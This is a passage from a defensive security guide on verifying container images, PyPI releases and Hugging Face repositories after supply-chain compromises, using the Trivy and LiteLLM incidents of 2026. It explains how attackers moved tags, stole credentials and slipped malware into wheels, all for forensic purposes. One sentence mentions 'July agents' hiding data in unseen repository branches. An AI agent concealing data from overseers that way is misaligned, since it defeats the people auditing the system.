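Signatures protect a cluster only if something checks them. Kubernetes can check them with an admission policy, a rule that the cluster applies before it starts a container. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* gives an example policy for the Sigstore Policy Controller. The policy covers image names that begin with `ghcr.io/berriai/litellm` and requires a signature from one exact release workflow. When someone asks the cluster to start a matching image, the controller finds its digest, retrieves the signature and checks the signer's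 identity. If the check fails, the cluster refuses the request.

The example also shows how a policy can leave gaps:

- It applies only in namespaces (divisions of a cluster) that an administrator has labeled for enforcement.
- LiteLLM also offers its images at `docker.litellm.ai`, a name that the policy's pattern does not match. What happens to those images depends on how the administrator has set the controller to treat unmatched names.
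- If a policy accepts several keys or identities, a signature from any one of them is enough, so an old key left in the list still counts.

An admission policy also acts when a container starts. Installing one after an intrusion does not remove an altered image that is already running.

A policy that checked only for LiteLLM's signature would have accepted the infected images in the October attack. By KIberblick's account, LiteLLM's official pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. The tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images on two registries until 14:20 UTC on October 21. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published an internal key in May and removed the file, but never revoked the key.

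LiteLLM replaced its signing key on October 23. It now tells users to trust a signature from the old key only on images published before the malicious release. Since November 15 it has signed images using a short-lived certificate tied to its release workflow, with no stored key. An attacker who controls that workflow could still get a valid signature.

### The state of the tools, and of machine-learning images

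Cosign is changing its signature format. Version 3 made the newer format the default, and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* announced that version 4 will drop the old functions. The latest release in August 2026 was 3.1.3, and the 3.1 series can verify both formats. Anyone who relies on older signatures as evidence would be wise to keep a version that can verify them.

The verifying program can also have flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes one from January that could make Cosign accept a signature accompanied by a log entry for something else. An attacker with a stolen identity could have used it to sign an image without leaving a log entry that the owner would recognize. A check made with an unpatched version may need repeating.

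Notation changes more slowly. Notary Project's *Notation v2.0.0-alpha.1* lists 1.3.2 as the latest stable release, with version 2 still in testing. For enforcement, Docker points Cosign users to the policy tool Kyverno and Notation users to Ratify, which works with Gatekeeper, another policy tool. Ratify 1.4.0 added checks for revoked certificates (CNCF, 2025). Without these checks, a signature made with a stolen key continues to verify.

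Docker Content Trust, an older signing system for Docker Hub, shuts down completely on December 8, 2026. Docker says fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads use it. Ordinary downloads will continue, but anyone who has turned on Content Trust must turn it off or move to another tool. An operator that wants to use old Content Trust signatures as a trusted reference should save them before the shutdown, since Docker can't make replacements on a publisher's behalf.

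Whether a machine-learning image is signed depends on its version and on who built it. LiteLLM has signed its images on GitHub's registry since version 1.83.0, and earlier images are unsigned. Several publishers offer the model server vLLM. Rancher's own build, *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, is marked as signed. Chainguard also builds its own *vllm-openai* image and signs its containers with Sigstore. Neither company's signature can verify an image from the vLLM project itself.

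Rancher's listing also shows a critical vulnerability in the vLLM version inside its signed image, fixed in a later release. Scanning for such flaws is separate from signing. The *NGC Catalog User Guide* says NVIDIA scans all software in the catalog for known vulnerabilities and exposed private keys, but a clean scan doesn't identify the publisher. Users of images from NVIDIA, PyTorch or Hugging Face should look for a signature on the exact digest they run and confirm the expected signer's identity with the publisher.

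### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known flaws in container images. Many build systems run it, often giving it access to their passwords and keys.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a privileged token. The team disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The project's advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), suggests that the attackers used a still-valid credential to steal the new ones during the few days the replacement took.

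On March 19 the attackers created a release tag for version 0.69.4, which started Trivy's release pipeline. Their commit made the build machine download malicious source files from a lookalike domain, so the malicious code never entered the main branch. The pipeline published the compromised container images to Docker Hub, GitHub's registry and Amazon's public registry, and also released compromised Linux packages. The malicious release remained available for about three hours.

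Comparing digests would not have caught this image, because a real build had produced it. Checking its signature might not have helped either. The advisory's list of malicious image digests includes an entry labeled as the signature for 0.69.4, which suggests that the pipeline signed the image as usual. The advisory's instructions for verifying the safe version 0.69.2 accept any identity under Aqua Security's GitHub organization. They also check the signing times in Rekor, which all fall on March 1 for 0.69.2. This second check helps because an attacker who controls a pipeline can sign a new image but cannot easily backdate the log entry.

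The attackers also moved the tags of Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their build workflows. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), an early analysis, reported that they had moved 75 of 76 version tags, and Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, gave the same figure. The project's advisory later gave 76 of 77.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains how the attackers disguised the changes. For each tag, they took the latest code, replaced one script, and copied the author, dates and message from the commit the tag used to point to. The new script ran the password stealer and then the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

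An investigator could find flaws in the forgery. The copied commits lacked the GitHub signature that the originals had. A copied commit might be dated 2021 even though the commit directly before it was made in March 2026. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags, perhaps because the attackers published locked releases after moving them. During the cleanup, the maintainers could not reuse the old names and had to publish the genuine versions under new ones.

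Only tag 0.35.0 did not move. The advisory credits GitHub's immutable-release feature. Aqua Security gives that reason too, but its post also says that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers were using as their base, so moving it risked drawing attention. This evidence is not enough to prove that the feature works.

On March 22, after the first cleanup, the attackers used a separately stolen login to push images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub. The images were available for about ten hours. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, found that neither had a matching release or tag on GitHub and that `latest` now pointed to 0.69.6. Two images without a build and one moved tag are easy to detect with the inventory.

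Users who had requested a safe Trivy image by its digest were unaffected. The advisory lists digests of the bad images for several processor types, but for 0.69.5 it has none for amd64. Most servers use amd64, so a search based only on that list could miss a copy.

LiteLLM was among the projects that had not pinned their Trivy version. LiteLLM's maintainers believe that a malicious copy of Trivy ran during a security scan in their build system and read the release credentials stored there. The attack that followed in March compromised LiteLLM's PyPI package but not its official image.

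## Checking published packages

The attackers who stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials in March 2026 uploaded two new versions to PyPI, without needing to alter any file already there. Under PyPI's rules, someone with a stolen upload token can do little other than add new versions, so checking published packages is mostly a search for files that nobody in the project made.

### What a release contains, and what can change

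A release of a Python package is a version number with one or more files attached. One is usually a source archive, which holds the source code and build instructions. The others are wheels, which are zip files containing the package in ready-to-install form. An installer mostly just copies a wheel's contents into the `site-packages` folder. A package written only in Python needs one wheel, while one with compiled parts needs a wheel for each kind of system. LiteLLM 1.107.0, the version that attackers compromised in October, had seven wheels.

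PyPI publishes the SHA-256 digest of each file. Inside the wheel, RECORD lists a digest for every file to install, but in a more compact notation than hexadecimal, so an investigator who searches RECORD files for a hexadecimal digest will find nothing. For example, Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives the digest of the malicious `litellm_init.pth` in the compact notation, starting `ceNa7wMJ`. The same digest starts `71e35aef0309` in hexadecimal.

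PyPI never accepts a second file under a name that somebody has already used, even if the publisher has deleted the first. A digest that a user saved long ago therefore remains a good reference for that file. These changes are still possible:

| Change | Who can make it | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| Add a file | The publisher | A new version, or another wheel for a recent one |
| Yank a release | The publisher | Installers skip it unless the user asks for that exact version |
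| Delete a file or release | The publisher | Nobody can download it from PyPI, and it disappears from the public list |
| Quarantine a project | PyPI's administrators | Nobody can install any version until the quarantine ends |

An upload token permits only the first of these. The others need a login to the website.

A file added to an existing release is easy to overlook. Suppose version 1.4 of a package has a single wheel that works on every system, and an attacker adds a second wheel labeled for Linux and one version of Python. pip, the standard installer, prefers the more specific wheel, so Linux users with that version of Python who ask for 1.4 get the attacker's file. The original is still on PyPI with its original digest. A check that goes through version numbers rather than files would miss the added wheel.

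### Comparing a release with its source

The procedure follows from this:

1. List every release and every file in it, with digests and upload times.
2. Match each file to a tag in the source repository and to a run of the build system.
3. Compare the contents of the file with the source at that tag.
4. Treat any file without a matching tag or run as suspect until somebody can explain it with evidence.
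5. Ask people outside the organization to repeat the check.
6. Publish the list of verified versions, with the digest of each file.

PyPI's public list leaves out deleted releases, so it is not enough for the first step. Maintainers can check the project's event history in their PyPI account, and outsiders sometimes have records of the deleted releases. The timeline in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) relies partly on metadata that Endor Labs, another security company, captured before the malicious versions disappeared.

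*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post from Mozilla.ai, suggests fetching a package with `pip download`, unzipping the wheel and comparing it with the tagged source. This is fine for a quick look, but pip downloads only the file that suits the machine it runs on. If that file is a source archive, pip may run the package's build code to read the metadata. For a suspect package, it is safer to fetch every file directly from its link on PyPI and unpack it without installing anything.

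Git makes the comparison fairly quick because it already identifies each source file by a digest of its contents. Git adds a short header before hashing, so its digest differs from an ordinary hash of the same file. The investigator computes the Git digest of each published file and looks for it in the repository at the tag. A published file with no match is either missing from the repository or different from the version there.

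Some differences between a wheel and its source repository are normal, because build tools add metadata, write the version number into a file and leave out tests. Compiled files have no counterpart in the repository, so checking them requires a rebuild. But a Python file in the wheel that differs from the same file in the repository needs an explanation.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, ran its tests, security scans and releases in a shared environment on the build service CircleCI. LiteLLM's written account of a town hall held after the attack lists this as a contributing factor, along with the unpinned Trivy scanner and publishing credentials stored as fixed secrets.

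OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, states as fact that the credentials leaked through Trivy. The evidence for the exact route is weaker. Boost Security checked CircleCI logs from March 19 to 24, and every run it sampled had installed the clean Trivy version 0.69.3. Snyk blames the compromised Trivy GitHub action, but Boost Security found no use of that action in LiteLLM's workflows. Its best guess is that a developer or a build job fetched the compromised version of Trivy some other way, perhaps from Trivy's GitHub releases or as a container image.

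If the theft happened on a developer's laptop, replacing the build system's secrets covers only some of what the attackers took. The scanning job alone had access to more than 230 secrets, including credentials for PyPI, GitHub and Docker Hub.

On March 24, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Version 1.82.7 had a password stealer hidden in `proxy_server.py` that ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added `litellm_init.pth`, which ran whenever Python started. Neither version had a release tag on GitHub or came from the normal pipeline, so both fail the second step of the procedure. They would also fail the third, because the public source contained neither the altered code nor the extra file.

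As far as the public record shows, a bug in the malware exposed the LiteLLM attack, and nobody found it by checking releases against tags. According to Snyk, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a plugin that installed LiteLLM indirectly when his computer ran out of memory. Each Python process the malware started triggered the `.pth` file again, which started another process. Without that bug, the malicious versions might have stayed up much longer.

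McMahon reported the problem in LiteLLM's GitHub repository at 11:48. An hour later the attackers, who by then also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, closed the report. They also flooded it with generic comments, such as "Thanks for the tip!", from what look like stolen developer accounts. Boost Security counted 293 of these among the 334 comments. After an intrusion, the project's own issue tracker may be a bad place to coordinate a check or announce its results.

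Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and Snyk about three hours. PyPI, which has the server records, gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine in its *Incident Report* (2026), with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI received the first user report after 1 hour 19 minutes and took another 1 hour 12 minutes to act on it. According to Snyk's timeline, the versions were deleted and the quarantine lifted at 15:27. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00, a longer period than any of these estimates.

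### The audit of older releases

LiteLLM then had to find out whether its earlier releases were clean. The stolen token could not have altered files already on PyPI, but the attackers might have gained access earlier than anyone thought and uploaded a malicious version that looked like a routine release. LiteLLM says its team checked the last 20 versions by hand and found no sign of compromise, and that Veria Labs, a security firm, independently reviewed the result. LiteLLM does not say whether Veria Labs downloaded the files and repeated the checks or only read the team's results, which would be weaker evidence.

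The method is public. For each release, the team computed the SHA-256 digest, scanned for known traces of the attack, and compared the contents with a commit in the source repository. The scan adds relatively little because it can only find malware that resembles the March malware, whereas the comparison with source can also find new kinds.

LiteLLM published its audit results as tables, which is good practice, but the PyPI table is incomplete. The post says the audit covered every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker. The PyPI table lists 20 versions, starts at 1.81.3 and omits 1.81.4 without explanation. Only the container image table goes back to 1.78.0. The PyPI table also gives a single digest for each version, with no file name. A user who has the source archive can't tell whether the digest is for that archive or the wheel, and an extra wheel added to a release would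 not show up.

Version 1.81.15 appears in both tables, but with different commits for the package and the image. The difference may well have an innocent cause, such as a later fix before the image build, but it means that a version number alone does not identify the source. The investigator therefore has to record a commit for each file.

A comparison with Git also assumes that the repository is sound. LiteLLM says that its GitHub repository was not compromised and that no malicious code reached the main branch. But according to Boost Security's records, the attackers used the maintainer's account to make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes, so they could probably have changed the source as well. A Git commit's identifier is a digest that covers the files and the history before them. Anyone who copied the repository before the attack can look up the listed commits and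 confirm that they have the same contents.

LiteLLM also hired Mandiant, Google's security-investigation company, to examine the build and publishing chain, find the source of the attack and help verify the code. Neither LiteLLM's security update nor its town-hall account includes Mandiant's findings, so the published assurance comes mainly from the team's comparison and Veria Labs' review.

The bad code didn't get into LiteLLM's official Docker image through an ordinary build because the build used pinned dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from the compromised PyPI packages. Someone with the Docker credentials could still have uploaded a bad image directly, so LiteLLM had to check the images themselves. The newest image in its table is 1.82.3.

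LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its credentials and removed about 6,000 open branches from its repository. Removing branches leaves an attacker fewer places to hide code, but an operator should copy them first, since they may contain evidence. LiteLLM resumed releases on March 30 with version 1.83.0. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes a new pipeline with isolated environments for tests and scans, a separate repository for releases, signed images, and trusted publishing in place of stored PyPI credentials.

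### October: a malicious release with a tag

The second attack, on October 21, 2026, was a harder test. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that the attackers used a leaked key to obtain a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. They tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection blocking it and pushed the change.

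A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier the same week, the company had relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could approve a release together. The attackers had two engineers' tokens, so they started the release with one and approved it with the other. The package went live at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. Martin reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads.

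LiteLLM 1.107.0 had a tag and a run of the official pipeline. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, used Git's digests to compare every file in the source archive with the repository. The tag pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC whose version number was 1.108.0, but the archive matched a later commit, from 08:50, except for five edited files.

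Four of the five edits each added a harmless line and also appeared in genuine LiteLLM releases. The fifth added `data = "cook"` to the build settings in `pyproject.toml`, which made the build tool copy a folder called `cook` into every wheel. The source archive didn't include that folder, so anyone who compared only the archive would have found just one suspicious line. Comparing the wheels with the public repository would have exposed the malware, as three files that weren't in the repository.

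| Check | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (March) | 1.107.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|
| File against the digest on PyPI | Match | Match |
| Tag in the public source | None | Present, but on a different commit |
| Run of the official pipeline | None | Present |
| Source archive against the source | Extra `.pth` file in 1.82.8 | One suspicious line |
| Wheel against the source | Altered code in both, extra file in 1.82.8 | Three extra files |

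Tags and build runs are easy to check, and checking them would have been enough in March. In October, only the package contents clearly revealed the attack. Checking the contents was harder than necessary because LiteLLM's genuine releases routinely differ from its repository, so an investigator has to sort through harmless edits to find the malicious one. A project can help by building each release from exactly the commit it tags.

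### Trusted publishing and attestations

With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. If the statement matches the maintainer's settings, PyPI issues an upload token that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token for a compromised scanner to steal. PyPI lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState as supported services, but not CircleCI, which LiteLLM was using in March.

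The workflow can use the same identity to sign an attestation for each source archive or wheel and upload the two together. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024) sets out the standard. PyPI's *Attestation internals* explains that the signer should match the project's trusted publisher, so a user learns which project's workflow signed the file. PyPI's older PGP signatures identified only a key, and the user had to find out whose it was.

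Most projects that already use trusted publishing get attestations automatically. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says that the official GitHub action for publishing to PyPI creates them by default. Users can see them on a file's details page, and programs can fetch them through PyPI's Integrity API.

Verification is weak at installation because an ordinary `pip install` compares the download with the digest that PyPI lists for it and does not require an attestation. Pip's stricter mode accepts only files whose digests the user has listed, so it would have protected anyone whose list still had the digest for 1.82.6. Snyk says this mode would have passed 1.82.8, but that is true only for a user who had listed the malicious file's digest, for example by updating the list that afternoon.

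Adoption of attestations and trusted publishing is uneven. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* tracks whether the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI have attestations for their latest release, but there seems to be no separate count for machine-learning packages. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the March attack. Mozilla.ai says it publishes its competing library, any-llm, only this way and that no maintainer holds a PyPI token. Someone responding to an intrusion should look up the exact files in use, since a package may have attestations for some releases and not others.

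### What attestations would have shown for LiteLLM

In March, attestations would have helped only if LiteLLM had already been using them. It was publishing with stored credentials, so a missing attestation on 1.82.7 would not have looked unusual. Even if earlier releases had attestations, a person or program would have had to notice the missing one within two and a half hours and refuse to install the package. LiteLLM would also have had to delete its old upload tokens, because they keep working after a project adopts trusted publishing.

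Attackers can still use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package under trusted publishing, although Mozilla.ai's post says they can't and that trusted publishing eliminates this kind of attack entirely. The October attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to publish a malicious LiteLLM release, 1.107.0, after the project had moved to trusted publishing. If LiteLLM's workflow used the default settings, the release would have had a valid attestation from the correct publisher.

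That attestation would have identified the release repository, because LiteLLM keeps its release workflow separate from its main source code. It would not have shown that the workflow had fetched the code from somewhere else. An investigator with access to the release repository could have used the attestation to find the exact commit the workflow ran from, and seen the changed address there. Build provenance, which Dholakia listed in the spring as a future step, can also record a build's inputs.

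## Checking model, dataset and Space repositories

PyPI never accepts a second file under an old name, but Hugging Face repositories are meant to change. A model's owner can upload new weights under the same file name at any time, and most users download whatever is on the main branch. These files have no build records, so the platform has to rely on its detailed history of each repository, which is good evidence as long as the intruder could not rewrite it.

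### From a branch name to the stored bytes

Models, datasets and Spaces all use Git. A commit's identifier depends on its contents and the history before it, so changing a file in an old commit changes the identifier of every later commit. A branch such as `main` is a name for the newest commit in a line of work, called the branch's head.

Git handles large files badly because anyone who copies a repository also receives every old version. Hugging Face therefore stores large files elsewhere and keeps a short text file, called a pointer, in Git. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the real file's SHA-256 digest and size. Hugging Face used to store the large files with Git LFS, a common Git extension, but now mainly uses Xet, a system it acquired in August 2024.

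Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 KB and stores identical chunks only once, even if they come from different repositories. It packs the chunks into blocks of up to 64 MB, called xorbs, and keeps a list for each file of which chunks to take from which xorbs. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* gives the example of a 20 GB file with 312,500 chunks.

Suppose a user asks for `model.safetensors`, a weight file of about 100 MB, from the main branch of a small model. The digests here are invented, except that 2cf2… again stands in for the digest of the genuine file:

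| Step | What the software looks up | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The branch `main` | Commit a1c4… |
| 2 | `model.safetensors` in that commit | A pointer with the SHA-256 digest 2cf2… |
| 3 | The Xet hash for that file | e83b… |
| 4 | The recipe for e83b… | 1,024 chunks from xorb 90ab…, then 576 from xorb 33e9… |
| 5 | Where to fetch those chunks | Temporary web links to the right parts of the two xorbs |
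| 6 | The chunks themselves | Compressed data, which the user's software unpacks and joins in order |

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Xet finds a file by its own hash, built from the hashes of the file's chunks, rather than by the SHA-256 digest. Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* has the uploader compute both hashes, then commit an ordinary pointer that contains the SHA-256 digest. The company's overview also mentions a "Xet backed hash" field, but if the committed pointer lacks it, the platform must store the link between the two hashes in its own records, outside Git. Someone who altered that link could send users a different file, and steps 4 to 6 would still run without error.

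The user's software may not detect an altered file. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* requires it to check that each run of chunks has the expected length, but the listed steps include no hash check. A length check detects a broken download but would pass an altered weight file of the same size. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains that a program can recompute the file's Xet hash from the data it received. To detect a false link in step 3, which the Xet hash would not expose, the user has to compute the SHA-256 digest of the finished file and compare it with the one in the Git pointer.

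Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a library that stores each model much like a container image. The program checks the digest of each part after a download. An operator could therefore check such a library in much the same way as an image registry.

### Where an intruder could write

The same weight file can go wrong in several places, and no single check covers them all:

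| Where the intruder can write | What could change | A check that would reveal it | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's account, through a stolen token | A new commit, uploaded in the normal way | Asking the owner about each commit in the exposure window | Comparing files with their pointers, since the intruder's upload has a correct pointer |
| A branch | The name points to another commit, perhaps an old one with a known flaw | Comparing branch heads with an earlier copy | Comparing files with their pointers |
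| Git storage | Small files, pointers or the whole history | Comparing commit identifiers with an earlier copy | Comparing large files with the new pointers |
| Object storage, which holds the xorbs | The contents of large files | Recomputing each file's SHA-256 digest and comparing it with the pointer | Comparing branch heads |
| The platform's database | The link between the two hashes, the upload logs, or the signing keys listed for an account | Downloading files as a user would and comparing them with the pointers, and comparing the records with an outside copy | Checking each xorb against its own hash |

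A stolen user token is probably the most common of these problems, and the hardest for the platform to detect by computation, because the upload is technically correct. An intruder can do less damage with a narrower credential. Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* says that Xet's storage server accepts tokens limited to one repository and one revision, with either read or write permission. With only a storage token, an intruder could add data to Xet, but the new file would not appear in the repository until somebody committed a pointer to it.

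Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* says that nobody can modify a file's content once Xet has stored it, but this describes only what the Xet service allows. An intruder with credentials for the underlying cloud storage might still overwrite a xorb without renaming it. Rechecking the xorb's hash would reveal the change, since the contents would no longer match. Because repositories share chunks, one altered xorb could affect files in many repositories, and the operator would have to search the recipes for every file that uses it.

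Users can protect themselves against a moved branch by requesting a commit identifier instead of `main`. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends this pinning for Hugging Face and Ollama, mainly to keep a program's behavior consistent. After an intrusion, a pinned identifier also records which version the user meant to run. Like a lock file, it is good evidence only if it predates the exposure window.

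### Comparing repositories with an earlier copy

The checks work best in this order, because the first two are cheap and reduce the work for the others:

1. List every branch, tag and other reference in each repository, and compare the list with a copy from before the intrusion.
2. Where a head has moved, find out whether the old commit is still part of the new history.
3. Match each commit from the exposure window to a logged user action.
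4. Recompute the stored files and compare them with their pointers.

An easy first step is to compare the identifiers of each repository's outermost commits, or heads, with an earlier record. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) points out that if they match, nobody has altered any commit that leads up to them. The commits include the pointers to large files, so matching heads also confirm the expected digest of each of those files. An operator can store the heads of millions of repositories in a file of modest size, and saving a copy offline every day would be sensible.

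With an earlier list from July 6 and a window of July 9 to 13, the comparison might give:

| Reference | Commit on July 6 | Commit now | Old commit still in the history? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `main`, model A | a1c4… | a1c4… | Yes, it is still the head | Hash the stored files |
| `main`, model B | 5e02… | 9d77… | Yes | Match the added commits to logged actions |
| `main`, dataset C | 31f8… | c60a… | No | Find out who rewrote the history, and compare the files |
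| Pull request 3, dataset C | None | 77b1… | Not applicable | Open it and look for hidden data |

If the platform has no trusted record of its repositories from before the intrusion, its users may have one. Hugging Face's Python library keeps downloads in a local cache, where it records which commit a branch pointed to and names each large file by its SHA-256 digest. A cache from before the intrusion is therefore evidence of both the branch's commit and the file contents at that time.

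A missing old commit means somebody rewrote the history, often for innocent reasons. Developers correct their last commit or tidy up a series of them, and Hugging Face's library has a function that replaces a branch's history with a single commit. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a research project with a public repository, documents a typical case. An archive with the full text of seventeen sources was committed by accident and had to be removed before the repository could be published. The removal changed the identifiers of 54 of the repository's 251 commits but left every author, email address, date and subject line unchanged.

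An intruder could rewrite a repository in the same way. The list of commits would still show familiar names, dates and messages, so the investigator has to compare commit identifiers. If those differ, the next step is to compare the files. If the old and new heads contain the same files with the same digests, users of that branch get the same bytes as before, even though the history has changed.

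The comparison has to include references that ordinary users never see, such as the branches where the July agents hid data. Hugging Face also stores pull requests as separate references, which a normal Git clone leaves out, and it uses another reference for dataset copies that it automatically converts to Parquet, a table format. The conversion service writes those copies, so an intruder who controlled it might be able to alter the data that some users load without touching the owner's files. An operator should regenerate the converted copies or compare them with the originals.

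### Matching commits to people

To find out who made a commit, the investigator should use the platform's log of which account uploaded it, with which token, from what network address and when. The author and date in the commit can't establish this, because Git lets people enter anything there. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* illustrates this with a commit under Elon Musk's name and email address.

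Hugging Face lets users copy files between repositories and Storage Buckets (a separate kind of storage without version history) by transferring only the hashes, so no large upload is needed. A search of network records for large transfers would miss a weight file that arrived this way.

If an intruder used a stolen token, the log shows an ordinary upload by the real owner's account. An unfamiliar network address or a strange hour may reveal the intrusion, but the owner has to confirm having made the commit. In July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but many accounts on a large hub belong to people who no longer use them and will never check. The operator might mark an unconfirmed commit as unresolved and keep the previous version available.

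### Signed commits

A signature made with the owner's private key would settle many of these cases. The signature covers the commit, the commit includes the pointer, and the pointer contains the digest of the weights, so one signature extends to the whole model. Someone with only a stolen token could upload a new commit but could not sign it. (Signing a model's files directly is a separate method.)

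On Hugging Face, an owner can sign commits with GPG, a signing program, and add the public key to their account. The website then marks a signed commit as verified if the signature is valid, or as unverified if it cannot confirm the signature. Unsigned commits have no mark.

Very few owners have signed their commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face from 2023 and found about 1,240 with a signature, of which only 296 were valid, or roughly one for every 6,800 commits. The researchers could not determine why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys and declined to share them.

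The unpublished keys are also a problem after an intrusion. A reply in an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, confirms that the platform had no feature for looking up another user's key, so Git's own verification command could give a different result from the website. If that is still true, outsiders have to trust the website's verified mark, and an intruder who could edit the platform's database might add a key to somebody's account and get the mark for their own commits. Owners can give other people a way to check signatures by publishing their keys elsewhere.

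Signing is more common on GitHub, but the overall rates overstate how often developers sign commits themselves. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 33% of about 870,000 commits. The share fell to 9.65% after it excluded commits made by bots or through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits, but only 0.74% of authors had ever signed with their own key.

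A platform's automatic signature shows that a commit came through the platform, but it would look the same if an intruder had logged in as the owner and edited a file on the website. Such signatures can still expose a forgery made elsewhere, as they did when attackers copied the details of old Trivy commits. On a hub where almost nobody signs, though, a missing signature means very little unless that owner had always signed before.

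### The cost of hashing a hub

In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation listed over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. The same page also gives a figure of over 500,000 public datasets, which matches the company's review of 2025 and so may be out of date. With either figure, there are only a few million branch heads to compare, which a computer can do quickly.

Reading every stored file takes far longer. A worker that hashes 2 GB per second needs about 139 hours for one petabyte (a million gigabytes). Hugging Face already stored over 30 petabytes in November 2024, according to its *From Files to Chunks* (2024), and one worker would need about 174 days to hash 30 petabytes at that speed. A hundred workers could finish in under two days, but the storage system would have to deliver 200 GB per second while still serving its users.

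A single customer can account for a noticeable part of this. Ai2 (2026), a nonprofit that publishes open models and their training data, announced in August that Hugging Face was raising Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes. If Ai2 filled that space, one worker would take more than eleven days to hash it.

Xet's design lets the operator check files while reading less data. The operator can read each xorb once, even if hundreds of files share it, to confirm that its chunks match their hashes, and then recompute every file's Xet hash from the list of chunk hashes without reading the data again. Each 32-byte hash covers a chunk of about 64 KB, so the list is around two thousand times smaller than the data.

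This does not produce the SHA-256 digest in the pointer, which has to be computed from the complete file. The operator still has to check the link between the two hashes, either by reading the whole file or by comparing the link with a copy saved before the intrusion. These links are worth saving offline with the branch heads, because without them the quicker check leaves step 3 untested.

An operator can also start with the files that matter most, such as those in popular repositories or in storage that a stolen credential could write to. Checking a random sample takes even less work, but it can easily miss a single altered file.

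### Hashing on graphics processors

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of calculations at once, so researchers have tried hashing them there too. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry hashes a model once it is in GPU memory, building a Merkle tree from blocks of 8,192 bytes. The fastest version reads each layer in place. For GPT2-XL, this used 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8.6 GB when the layers were first copied together.

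On one workstation GPU, that version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method on a 64-core processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, the gain was at most 30 times on that GPU and 52 times on a faster one, because modern processors have special instructions that already make SHA-256 fast. GPT2-XL was the largest model tested, and many current models are far bigger.

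For datasets, Sentry hashes each sample and adds the hash to a running total. The total doesn't depend on the order of the samples, which training programs usually shuffle. Preparing and checking data this way was up to 27 times as fast as on a CPU for a set of images, and up to 10 times as fast for a set of texts.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar design from Intel. It can hash many models at once, and it loads models too large for GPU memory in pieces. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each. That is a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, so the 2 GB per second in the petabyte example is realistic.

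The paper says that its method cuts the time needed to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but it does not give timings for individual models as Gan and Ghodsi do. It also claims that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. This can only apply to data already in GPU memory, because by the paper's figures the connection to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, or one gigabyte in about 31 milliseconds. The design is also supposed to let the hardware prove that nobody tampered with the check, but this depends on a future Intel feature.

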